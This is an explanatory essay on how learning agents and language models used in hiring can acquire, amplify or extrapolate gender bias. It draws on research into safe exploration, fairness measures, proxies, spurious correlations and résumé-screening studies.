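# Safe exploration and gender bias: how learning agents treat people and situations their training data did not cover

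## Background: learning from records, learning by trial, and unfair treatment

Safe exploration is the research problem of how an artificial intelligence system can learn by trial while keeping the harm from its trials within set limits. A machine-learning system has a gender bias if it systematically treats or portrays people differently according to their gender. The two subjects overlap when a system repeatedly makes decisions about people and learns from the results. It must sometimes make decisions about people whom its data describe poorly, and those decisions determine which data it gets next.

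### A hiring agent

Each month, a hypothetical firm has ten posts to fill and a hundred applicants. It leaves the choice to an agent, a program that chooses actions and may learn from their results. The firm first trains the agent on ten years of its own records, which list each past applicant's education, experience and gender and, for the people it hired, how well they performed. The agent then picks ten applicants each month. Six months later it receives a performance rating for each of them, but nothing about the other ninety. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studies a similar real case, the choice of applicants for first-round interviews at a Fortune 500 firm.

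The training distribution is the mix of cases in the records. If nine in ten engineers on file are men, the agent has plenty of evidence about male engineers and very little about female ones. An applicant unlike the people in the records, such as an army medic who wants to become a data analyst, is an out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, input.

The whole mix of applications and outcomes can change too. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write distribution shift as P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use, where X is the input (here the application) and Y the outcome to predict (here the performance). This happens if different kinds of people start to apply, or if the same people apply but the job has changed, so that the same application now goes with a different performance.

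An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. Its reward is a number that training adjusts the policy to increase. The hiring agent's reward is the performance rating that managers give, so if they rate people unfairly, the reward is unfair too.

### Learning by trial

When the agent trains on the records, someone else has already chosen what data it sees. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls this passive learning, in which the learner only has to generalise. Once the agent starts hiring, its choices determine which ratings it observes, and it has to balance earning a high reward against collecting informative data.

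The simplest formal version of that conflict is the bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. In Slivkins's (2019) *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an algorithm has K possible actions and T rounds. In each round it picks one action and observes a reward between 0 and 1 for that action only. In the contextual version, the algorithm first observes some facts about the case, called the context, and has to learn a policy that links contexts to actions, since no single action is best for everyone. Hiring fits the contextual version, with the application as context and performance as reward.

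Suppose the agent has one post left and two applicants with comparable qualifications. It predicts a rating of 0.70 for the man, based on 400 similar cases, and 0.65 for the woman, based on four. An agent that only exploits, meaning that it always chooses whatever looks best on present evidence, picks the man. It will do the same next month, because it will still have only four cases like the woman's. With so few cases, her true rating could well be above 0.70. An agent that explores, meaning that it chooses some actions partly for what it will learn from the result, might pick the woman for that reason. One common method ranks applicants by an upper confidence bound, a value that the true rating lies below with a stated probability, given the data so far. When there are few cases, the margin is wide and the bound is high.

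Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on the firm's applicants. They updated their exploit-only model with the outcomes of the people it selected, but the model gave no weight to the value of learning when it selected them. Under the firm's human recruiters, 9.4 per cent of interviewees were Black or Hispanic. The exploit-only model would have cut that share to 4.2 per cent, while an exploring model, which ranked applicants by upper confidence bounds, would have raised it to 24.3 per cent. The researchers estimate that the firm would eventually have hired 32 per cent of the exploit-only model's picks and 27 per cent of the exploring model's, both far above the 10 per cent for the recruiters' picks. Both models would have raised the share of women. A lack of exploration can shut out a group on which there is little data, but this study gives no evidence that it shut out women at this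 firm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and exploration are separate events

People often run together two things that can happen to the hiring agent, and either can happen without the other.

Suppose the firm opens an office abroad and receives applications with degrees and job titles that appear nowhere in its records. An agent that only exploits will still score and rank them all and take the top ten, so it acts on unfamiliar inputs without doing any exploration.

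Suppose the records include several hundred women with economics degrees, and the firm put nearly all of them into personnel work and hardly any into trading. The data then cover a new applicant like them well, but poorly cover placing her in trading. If the agent places her there partly to find out how she does, it is exploring. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the general point for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A policy can select actions that its data cover poorly even when the environment stays the same, and they class this as a problem of data coverage rather than as evidence that the environment has changed.

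The two events often coincide, which is probably why people confuse them. A rule that favours applicants the model is uncertain about will tend to favour unfamiliar ones. But the two events call for different precautions. When an input is unfamiliar, the model may give a confident score that nobody has reason to trust, so it helps to detect the unfamiliarity and perhaps pass the application to a person. An exploring agent takes uncertain actions on purpose, so the precautions need to address how bad the result may be and who would be harmed.

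### The safety vocabulary

Both ideas are older than the field of AI safety, but their place in its vocabulary goes back largely to Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, in which a system produces harmful results that its designer did not intend, and it lists five research problems. Two of them concern a system whose designer has specified the right objective and which still does harm, because its data are insufficient or badly chosen or its model is too crude:

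- **Safe exploration** is the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. The paper's example is a cleaning robot, which should try out mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift** is the problem of avoiding bad decisions, particularly silent and unpredictable ones, on inputs that may differ greatly from those in training. What the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

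For the second problem, they suppose that a model is trained on one distribution, p₀, and then used on another, p*. They want the model to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

Amodei and colleagues point out that common exploration rules "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. Epsilon-greedy picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with some small probability. R-max treats actions it has not yet explored as though they would bring high rewards. When a hiring agent that runs epsilon-greedy picks at random, it is as likely to put an untrained applicant in charge of a crane as to give a promising outsider a desk job. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that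 occasionally acts at random. Methods for limiting the harm include simulation and human oversight.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of very small test environments, gave a stricter definition, requiring agents to respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. The 2016 wording allows a harm if the agent learns enough from it, whereas a constraint holds whatever the agent could gain by breaking it. A robot's owner can weigh damage to the robot against what it learns, but when an agent experiments on job applicants, the firm benefits from what the agent learns while somebody else may bear the loss. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language model agents in these environments and, like the 2017 paper, treats safe exploration and distributional shift as separate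 tests.

None of this early work was about gender. Amodei and colleagues support research on fairness, among other subjects, but set it aside as a different class of problem from accidents.

### Stereotypes, and two kinds of harm

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, describe stereotyping as the tendency to assign to all members of a group features that only a few of them share. They also give it a simple geometry. Treat each person as a point p whose coordinates are measured traits, and pick one member of the group, c, as the exemplar. Stereotyping moves everyone in the group towards the exemplar:

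p_α = (1 − α)p + αc

Each person stays in place at α = 0, while α = 1 moves everyone in the group to the same point, erasing individual differences. Economists describe a similar practice, statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot measure an applicant's productivity uses the average of the applicant's group instead.

A gender stereotype in a model is a rule that assigns a person traits, skills or a likely outcome because of gender when the evidence about that person does not support it. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) turns this sort of definition into three tests. The first changes only the stated gender and checks whether the output changes. The second asks a question that the text leaves open and checks whether the model picks the person who fits the stereotype. The third gives no clue to gender and checks whether the model defaults to one gender. A model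 passes if it follows real evidence in the text or answers "can't tell" when information is missing.

The direction of the bias has to be measured. Havinga ran the gender swap on six decision models, which are language models built to choose quickly among fixed options. Five gave women significantly more favourable answers than men on questions such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. The effect was small, at most 1.5 percentage points in the average probability of a "yes". Some researchers count only negative generalisations as stereotyping, as *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) does for its tests in Spanish and Catalan. That restriction suits a study of derogatory beliefs, but favourable generalisations also matter in hiring, because an agent that overrates one gender takes jobs from the other.

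Researchers separate two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, as when the hiring agent gives women fewer of the ten posts. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. If the agent also writes a note on each applicant, and describes men as decisive but women with identical records as supportive, it does representational harm even in a month when it hires five men and five women.

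It is less clear how far representational bias leads to allocational bias. Abbasi and colleagues show mathematically that data distorted by stereotyping can produce unequal results in standard prediction methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. That seems too strong as a general rule. Earlier studies that Havinga reviews found that measures of bias inside a model do not reliably track bias in the applications built on it, so it is safer to measure the decisions themselves.

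### Two fairness measures that can disagree

A fairness measure is a formula that compares how groups fare. For the hiring agent, the two most common ones are:

Selection-rate gap = Pr(selected | man) − Pr(selected | woman)

True-positive-rate gap = Pr(selected | man, suitable) − Pr(selected | woman, suitable)

The selection-rate gap compares all male applicants with all female applicants, while the true-positive-rate gap compares only those who would do the job well. A selection-rate gap of zero is called demographic parity. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a true-positive-rate gap of zero as an alternative and called it equal opportunity. The paper's stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires that unsuitable applicants from each group have the same chance of selection.

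Here is a larger hiring round with invented numbers:

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 50 | |
| Selected | 40 | 40 | |
| Selected and suitable | 36 | 20 | |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| True positive rate | 72% | 40% | 32 points |

The agent selects men and women at the same rate. But a suitable man has a 72 per cent chance of a post and a suitable woman 40 per cent, because the agent chooses well among the men and no better than chance among the women. Hardt and colleagues warn of this pattern and say it can arise naturally when there is little or no training data on one group.

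The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that only 30 of the women were suitable, and that an agent selected all the suitable applicants and nobody else. The true-positive-rate gap would be zero, but the selection-rate gap would be 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity mainly because it rules out such an agent.

Equal opportunity depends on the label "suitable" being accurate. If managers rate women lower for the same work, an agent can close the measured gap and still pass on the managers' bias. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure. Anyone can compute selection rates from a list of decisions, but the true positive rate depends on how the rejected applicants would have performed, which the hiring agent never finds out.

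### Three routes to unfair behaviour

A hiring agent can learn a stereotype from its data and treat women and men unfairly as a result. The firm's records reflect whom the firm hired and promoted in the past. Training turns that pattern into a rule, which the agent may then apply to people very different from those in the records.

Selective feedback can preserve a stereotype, whatever its origin. The agent observes results only for the people it chooses, so if it underrates women and passes them over, it never gets the results that would correct the mistake.

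An agent can also form a stereotype while it explores, even if the records are not skewed. It tries a few people from each group, has good luck with one group in one kind of job, and stops trying the alternatives too early. Language models have done this in a hiring game with invented groups, about which they could have had no prior beliefs.

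## How skewed data teach a model to use gender

The hiring agent can learn a rule about gender even though nobody at the firm writes one into it, because training fits the agent to ten years of the firm's decisions and keeps whatever helps predict them.

### From records to a rule

Training usually means adjusting a model until its average error on the records is as small as possible. Suppose the firm has records of 1,000 engineers, 900 of them men. Then:

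average error = 0.9 × (error on men) + 0.1 × (error on women)

If the training data contain more than eight men for every woman, a change that lowers the average error on men by one point reduces the overall error even if it raises the average error on women by eight. Suppose an unbroken career predicts high ratings for men but predicts little for women. Training a simple model with a single weight for career breaks will then fit that weight mainly to the men, and the predictions will be worse for women even if every rating in the data is accurate.

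The ratings are often inaccurate. The answer a model learns to predict from a record is called the record's label. Label bias means that labels misstate what they stand for, and do so differently for different groups. Suppose the firm counts engineers as successful if a manager promoted them within three years, and managers promoted 60 per cent of the capable men but only 40 per cent of an equal number of equally capable women. A promotion is scored as 1 and no promotion as 0, and error is the squared difference between prediction and label. A model that ignores gender does best by predicting 0.5 for everyone, which gives an average error of 0.25. A model that predicts 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women has an average error of 0.24. Because training reduces error, it teaches the model to use gender even for this small gain.

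The example follows from a general result. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average label among people with the same features:

f*(x) = E[label | features = x]

Any feature that shifts the average label therefore enters the best-fitting rule, whether or not it is relevant to the job. Here the link between gender and success is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not reflect what the task is about. Developers usually check a model by testing it on records held back from training, but this will not catch the problem. The same managers made the promotions in those records, so the model that uses gender gets the better test score.

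### Why deleting the gender field fails

A model can still use gender after the gender field is deleted from its training data, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for it. Pursuit's *Discrimination by recruitment algorithms is a real problem* describes the best-known case, a tool that Amazon trained on past CVs. The tool learned to mark down applicants who used the word "women" in their CVs, as a member of a women's sports club might.

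Proxies are usually less blatant than that, but several weak ones together can strongly indicate gender. Suppose half the applicants are women, and five clues are each twice as common in women's applications as in men's and independent of one another. The odds that an applicant who shows all five is a woman are then 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Biased labels will push the model to give each clue a slightly negative weight, which lowers women's scores without a separate step to infer anyone's gender.

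In Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents*, researchers say it is nearly impossible to hide gender in a CV, because it shows in how people talk, where they work and what they study. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* reviews evidence that human employers may also infer gender from anonymous résumés. It also cites a finding that women whose cover letters use less feminine language are less likely to get male-dominated jobs.

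A firm could also delete the proxies, but it would lose some useful information. A career break is a clue to gender, but it may also mean that someone's technical knowledge is a few years old. If the firm deletes gender from its records altogether, it can no longer calculate the selection-rate gap or the true-positive-rate gap between men and women.

### How 80 per cent becomes 100 per cent

So far the model has only copied a skew. It can also enlarge one, which researchers call bias amplification.

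Suppose that 80 per cent of the surgeons in the training data are men, and a model has to name the more likely gender of a surgeon from a text that gives no evidence either way. The model has correctly learned that the probability of a man is 0.8. Since this is more than 0.5, it answers "man" for every such surgeon, so 100 per cent of its answers are male, compared with 80 per cent of the surgeons in the data.

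Always answering "man" is right by the usual standard of accuracy, since it is wrong only 20 per cent of the time. A model that answered "man" at random in 80 per cent of cases, to match the data, would be wrong 32 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). But the more accurate model gets every female surgeon wrong and makes no errors on male surgeons. Weak evidence that a surgeon is a woman does little to correct this. If the text contains a hint that is three times as likely for a woman as for a man, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of a man.

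The amplification happens at the last step, when the model turns a probability into a single answer. A model that output "80 per cent" or "can't tell" instead would not amplify the skew. Hiring has the same kind of step. The agent has to turn a hundred scores into ten offers, so a small difference near the cut-off decides who gets one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in the training photographs, but 84 per cent in the model's labels for new cooking photographs. The model did not label every cook a woman because photographs usually contain evidence of gender, but where that evidence was weak, it could infer gender from the kitchen. The researchers then added limits that kept the model's overall proportions close to those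 of the training data, which raised men's share from 16 to 20 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

A year earlier, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) had reported stereotypes at a more basic level, in word embeddings. These represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Differences between vectors capture relationships, so "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". In embeddings trained on news articles, "man" minus "woman" also roughly equalled "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". This pattern came entirely from which words journalists used together, as no one had labelled any of the words with a gender or a job.

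Their remedy was geometric. They used pairs such as "she" and "he" to estimate a gender direction g, a vector of length 1, and removed that component from every word w that ought to be neutral:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

Afterwards, "programmer" was no closer to "he" than to "she". But Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that words with similar stereotypes still sat near one another. "Nurse" remained close to "receptionist", for instance, so a simple program could still identify which words had been on the female side. Neighbouring words served as proxies for gender, just as other fields do when the gender field is deleted.

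### Language models that write and screen résumés

Both of those systems are long out of date. Current language models learn from far more text, and their developers train them further to avoid biased answers. *Automating inequality?*, published in the journal PNAS in November 2026, tested how such models write and then judge résumés.

The researchers had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompts and designed the experiment to separate differences in how the résumés were written from differences in how they were later evaluated (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). Antipov's Russian account of the results, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's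 Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program to predict from the remaining text which gender the model had been given. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends both masking demographic information in hiring and monitoring the results for each group. The 81 per cent figure is a good reason to monitor, because it shows that résumés can still reveal gender after masking.

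Other research has found distortions in content as well as tone. A study in *Nature*, summarised by Stanford (2025), found that when ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical people, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men. Older men received higher ratings even when the initial information was the same.

In the PNAS study, the gap between men's and women's scores depended on the occupation. Where women hold less than 10 per cent of the jobs, female applicants scored about 2.7 per cent lower than men. Where women hold more than 80 per cent, they scored higher by about the same amount. Antipov reports that the models contributed to these gaps both when they wrote résumés and when they scored them. The models could score the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the wording they had chosen when writing it also affected the score. A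 woman applying for a male-dominated job could therefore be disadvantaged at both stages.

In a simulated first screening, a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's in occupations where women make up less than 10 per cent of workers. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended salaries that were on average 1.6 per cent lower for women, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186.

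The effects are modest. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the salary difference is far below the real pay gap. He adds that small differences matter if software applies them to thousands or millions of applications. The experiments were in English, concerned the American labour market, and did not follow anyone through a real application.

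Simple remedies worked poorly. Asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent, regardless of occupation. Giving the models more detail about an applicant's education and experience made the résumés they wrote less stereotyped, presumably because the models had less to invent, but the bias in evaluation remained.

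### How an average hides opposite gaps

Across all 98 occupations, the average gap in screening scores was close to zero. That average is a weighted sum:

average gap = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where gⱼ is the gap in occupation j and wⱼ is that occupation's share of the applications. Suppose an audit covers only mechanics and nurses, with half the applications in each, and that women score 2.7 per cent lower as mechanics and 2.7 per cent higher as nurses. The average gap is zero, yet the model is unfair to women in one job and to men in the other. Now suppose three quarters of the applications are for nursing. The average becomes 0.25 × (−2.7) + 0.75 × 2.7, or about +1.4 per cent, and the audit concludes that the model favours women. The model has not changed at all.

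Carrasco Farré therefore argues that auditors should test hiring systems one occupation at a time. A model that favors men for some jobs and women for others also reinforces stratification, the sorting of groups into different kinds of jobs, by making it harder for women to become mechanics and for men to become nurses.

An earlier version of the project, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), reported that leading models discriminated against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. In the 2026 results, the discrimination was still concentrated in those occupations, but women were no longer at an overall disadvantage in screening. Newer models are the most likely reason for the change, though a different mix of occupations would have the same effect.

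### Passing the explicit test

A model can give unbiased answers to direct questions about gender and still make stereotyped associations. Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the beliefs people consciously hold and can report, from implicit bias, the associations they make automatically. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to language models in the PNAS paper *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

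They adapted a well-known psychological test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In the version for language models, the prompt contains a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and two names such as Ben and Julia. The model has to attach one of the names to each word. The score is:

score = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

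A model that gives all the career words to Ben and all the family words to Julia scores 1, and one that does the reverse scores −1. If Ben gets three of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.14. Bai and colleagues tested models that had shown little bias on explicit tests. They found significant bias in the expected direction on 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

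Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this might give them a chance to correct an automatic association. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on fifteen of the stereotypes, three of them about gender. They ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

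| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the scores of GPT and Claude by more than two thirds but made no significant difference to those of Gemini or Llama. The stereotype linking gender to careers was among those that shrank most. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched a reasoning setting on and off in the same model. For GPT, they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences in training could account for some of the drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step.

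Reasoning seems to weaken automatic associations only when they are social stereotypes. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things like damage and illness, and reasoning did not reduce those associations. This suggests that the models' training against biased answers contributes to the effect. If so, reasoning helps only when a model identifies a stereotype as one to avoid.

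### Studies in which models favour women

Many hiring tests have found a bias in favour of women. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs suited to the profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so any overall preference had to come from the names. All 22 models favoured women.

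Ten of the thirteen models tested in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) were also more likely to accept a woman than a man, by between 0.18 and 5.8 percentage points, and two showed no gap. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men, by 1.92 points. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs of applications and only the woman in 827.

However, the researcher Kyra Wilson says in Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* that the screening models she tested generally preferred men and white people. Black men had the worst outcomes, a finding she also stresses in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* for Brookings.

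Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps in the PNAS study explain why earlier research was contradictory, but they explain only part of it. Opposite gaps can cancel to give an average near zero, and a sample weighted towards one kind of job can shift the average in either direction. But Rozado covered 70 professions and found a preference for women in every model. The choice of jobs alone could produce that result only if the sample were very lopsided.

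The form of the question probably matters more. When Rozado had the models rate each CV on its own, the gap between men and women was negligible. When a model must choose between two equally good CVs, it has almost nothing to go on except the names, so a slight leaning can decide it, much as a probability of 0.8 decided the surgeon's gender. An employer who has a model score applicants one at a time would see far less of this preference than one who has it compare them in pairs.

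The kind of model also matters. Wilson's study tested retrieval models, which rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. These models are more like word embeddings than like a chatbot trained extensively against biased answers. Such training could plausibly overcorrect and make a chatbot favour women, which would fit the reversal after GPT-3.5-turbo. But the direction of the bias does not depend on the model alone. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes an earlier benchmark called JobFair in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. The Japanese study suggests that the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description. How researchers signal gender can also matter. When the PNAS researchers used names instead of stating the gender, five of their six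 models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 leaned towards higher pay for women.

Finally, the tests cover different parts of the process. Swapping the names on identical CVs tests only how a model evaluates CVs, not how it writes them. A model could slightly favour a woman when her CV is identical to a man's and still harm her chances by writing her a weaker one. To measure how much each of these explanations contributes, researchers would have to run the same models on the same occupations, with both paired choices and single ratings, and publish the gap for each occupation instead of one average.

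## Why unfamiliar inputs can make the bias worse

Most of the tests so far used ordinary CVs for ordinary jobs. A hiring agent will also receive applications unlike anything in its records, and a gender rule that normally has a small effect can decide the outcome of those applications. Under some conditions, though, an unfamiliar input makes a model treat men and women more alike.

### How a small gender term can decide everything

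This illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the agent scores candidates like this:

score = 2 × skill + 0.5 if the candidate is male

Skill has the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution among men and women, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the firm compares a randomly drawn man with a randomly drawn woman, the difference between their scores averages 0.5 in the man's favour and has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.83. The man therefore ranks higher with probability

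Φ(0.5 / 2.83) ≈ 0.57

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. So the man outranks the woman about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the gender term were absent.

Now suppose the candidates are leaving the army and send in service records, which were not in the model's training data. The model cannot estimate skill from these records, so it treats everyone's skill as average, but it can still infer gender from the first name at the top. The gender term is the same size as before, but differences in estimated skill can no longer outweigh it. Every man scores 0.5 and every woman scores 0, so the man wins 100 per cent of the comparisons.

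The change is gradual if the model can read part of the record. If it picks up only a fraction k of a candidate's skill, the formula becomes 2k × skill + 0.5, and the results are:

| Fraction of skill the model picks up | Chance that the man outranks the woman |
|---|---|
| All | 57% |
| A half | 64% |
| A quarter | 76% |
| A tenth | 96% |
| None | 100% |

If fifty men and fifty women apply for ten jobs, men can expect to get about six when the model estimates skill as accurately as usual, and all ten when it cannot estimate skill at all.

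The example assumes that the model loses the evidence about skill but keeps the evidence about gender. With a strange enough document, it could lose both. Whether real models behave like the example depends on how they process unfamiliar inputs, and researchers have studied three mechanisms.

### When a correlation stops holding

A model that has learned a spurious correlation does well on people who fit the correlation and fails on those who don't. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image model to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond or dark hair. About 94 per cent of the blond people in their dataset, CelebA, are women, according to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

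The model identified hair colour correctly in 94.8 per cent of new photographs. In the group where it did worst, it was right only 41.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which repeated the task, identifies this group as blond men. The model had learned to use gender as a clue to hair colour, so it called most blond men dark-haired.

This barely affects average accuracy because the group is so small. *ExMap* (2024) counts 180 blond men among the 19,962 test photographs, or 0.9 per cent. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than one point of average accuracy. But if someone used Sagawa and colleagues' model on a collection in which half the people were blond men, its accuracy would fall to about 68 per cent.

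Blond men are mildly unfamiliar to the model, and *Gradient Starvation* calls them "weakly" out-of-distribution. The training data contained many people with blond hair and many men, but few blond men. The same is true of female engineers for the hiring agent if its records contain many women and many engineers but few people who are both.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing what training minimises. Instead of the average error over all the photographs, they minimised the error of whichever group was doing worst:

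worst-group error = the largest of (error on group 1, error on group 2, …)

At first, the new objective left worst-group accuracy at 41.1 per cent. The ordinary model had already fitted 99.9 per cent of the training photographs in its worst group, so there was almost no training error left to reduce. It had in effect memorised the blond men it was shown without learning to recognise new ones. The researchers then added a strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder. With both the penalty and the new objective, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell to 93.5 per cent. With the ordinary objective, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, to 37.8 per cent, because the model then fitted the common groups instead of the rare one.

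Later researchers found a remedy that takes less computation. The early layers of a network turn a photograph into features, and the last layer turns the features into an answer. The features often include a usable measure of hair colour, but the last layer relies too much on gender. So an engineer can keep the early layers and retrain only the last one on photographs set aside for this. Oddly, this seemed to help even when the new photographs were as skewed as the old ones.

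Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works. They varied the balance of the data from one minority example for every twenty majority examples to equal numbers, and found that retraining gave significant gains only when the set-aside data were better balanced than the original training data. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the gains came from how networks compress their training examples. Methods that appeared to work without better-balanced data were creating that balance indirectly. Some, for instance, gave extra weight to the examples that the first model got wrong, many of which are exceptions to the stereotype.

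No method can remove a spurious correlation without examples that contradict it. To stop treating gender as a sign of engineering ability, the hiring agent needs records of capable female engineers, but it may have very few because of its past decisions.

### Why small groups get larger errors

A model can make larger errors on a group with few training examples even if gender has no correlation with the outcome. A model learns some patterns that occur in its training data only by chance, and these make up a larger share of what it learns about a group when it has few examples of that group.

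Sagawa and colleagues measured this on a second dataset, which combined photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. Even in a model trained with their new objective and the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images. For the largest group, it dropped by 1.0 point. They suggest allowing for this with a correction that depends on the number of examples in the group, n:

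expected extra error ≈ C / √n

where C is a constant that the developer has to tune. With records of 900 male and 100 female engineers, the allowance for women would be three times as large as for men, since √(900/100) = 3. To halve a group's allowance, a firm would need four times as many examples of it.

If the larger errors are random, they raise some women's scores and lower others, so the firm may hire as many women as before. But capable women then lose posts to less capable women whom the model overrated, as happened in the earlier hiring round with equal selection rates. The errors become systematic when the model has too little evidence about women and instead applies a pattern it learned mainly from men, such as a heavy penalty for career breaks.

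### Drifting towards a constant guess

Many researchers expected neural networks to behave erratically on very strange inputs and to give wrong answers with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. Their hypothesis is that, as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions tend to move towards the best constant guess, which is the single answer that would have given the lowest average error in training if the network had ignored its input:

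best constant guess = the value c that minimises (1/N) × [loss(c, y₁) + … + loss(c, y_N)]

Here y₁ to y_N are the labels in the training data, and the loss is the measure of error used in training. For squared error, the best constant guess is the average label, which for the hiring agent is the average performance rating in its records. For a model that assigns probabilities to categories, the best constant guess gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If 80 per cent of the labels are "man", it gives "man" a probability of 80 per cent.

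The researchers trained networks on eight datasets and then tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. They tested networks trained on clean photographs of objects and animals on noisy photographs, or on sketches and other artistic versions. They tested a network trained on medical images of skin on images from patients in other countries, and one that estimated age from faces on blurred faces. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the test used reviews by new reviewers. To measure how much the new inputs differed from the training inputs, the researchers trained a simple program to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the best constant guess.

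Kang and colleagues attribute this to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds fixed numbers. The signal stays strong when the input is familiar, because it lines up well with the weights. Unfamiliar inputs line up poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers mostly determine the output, which is then close to the best constant guess. The researchers observed each step in networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, and proved supporting results for a simplified kind of network.

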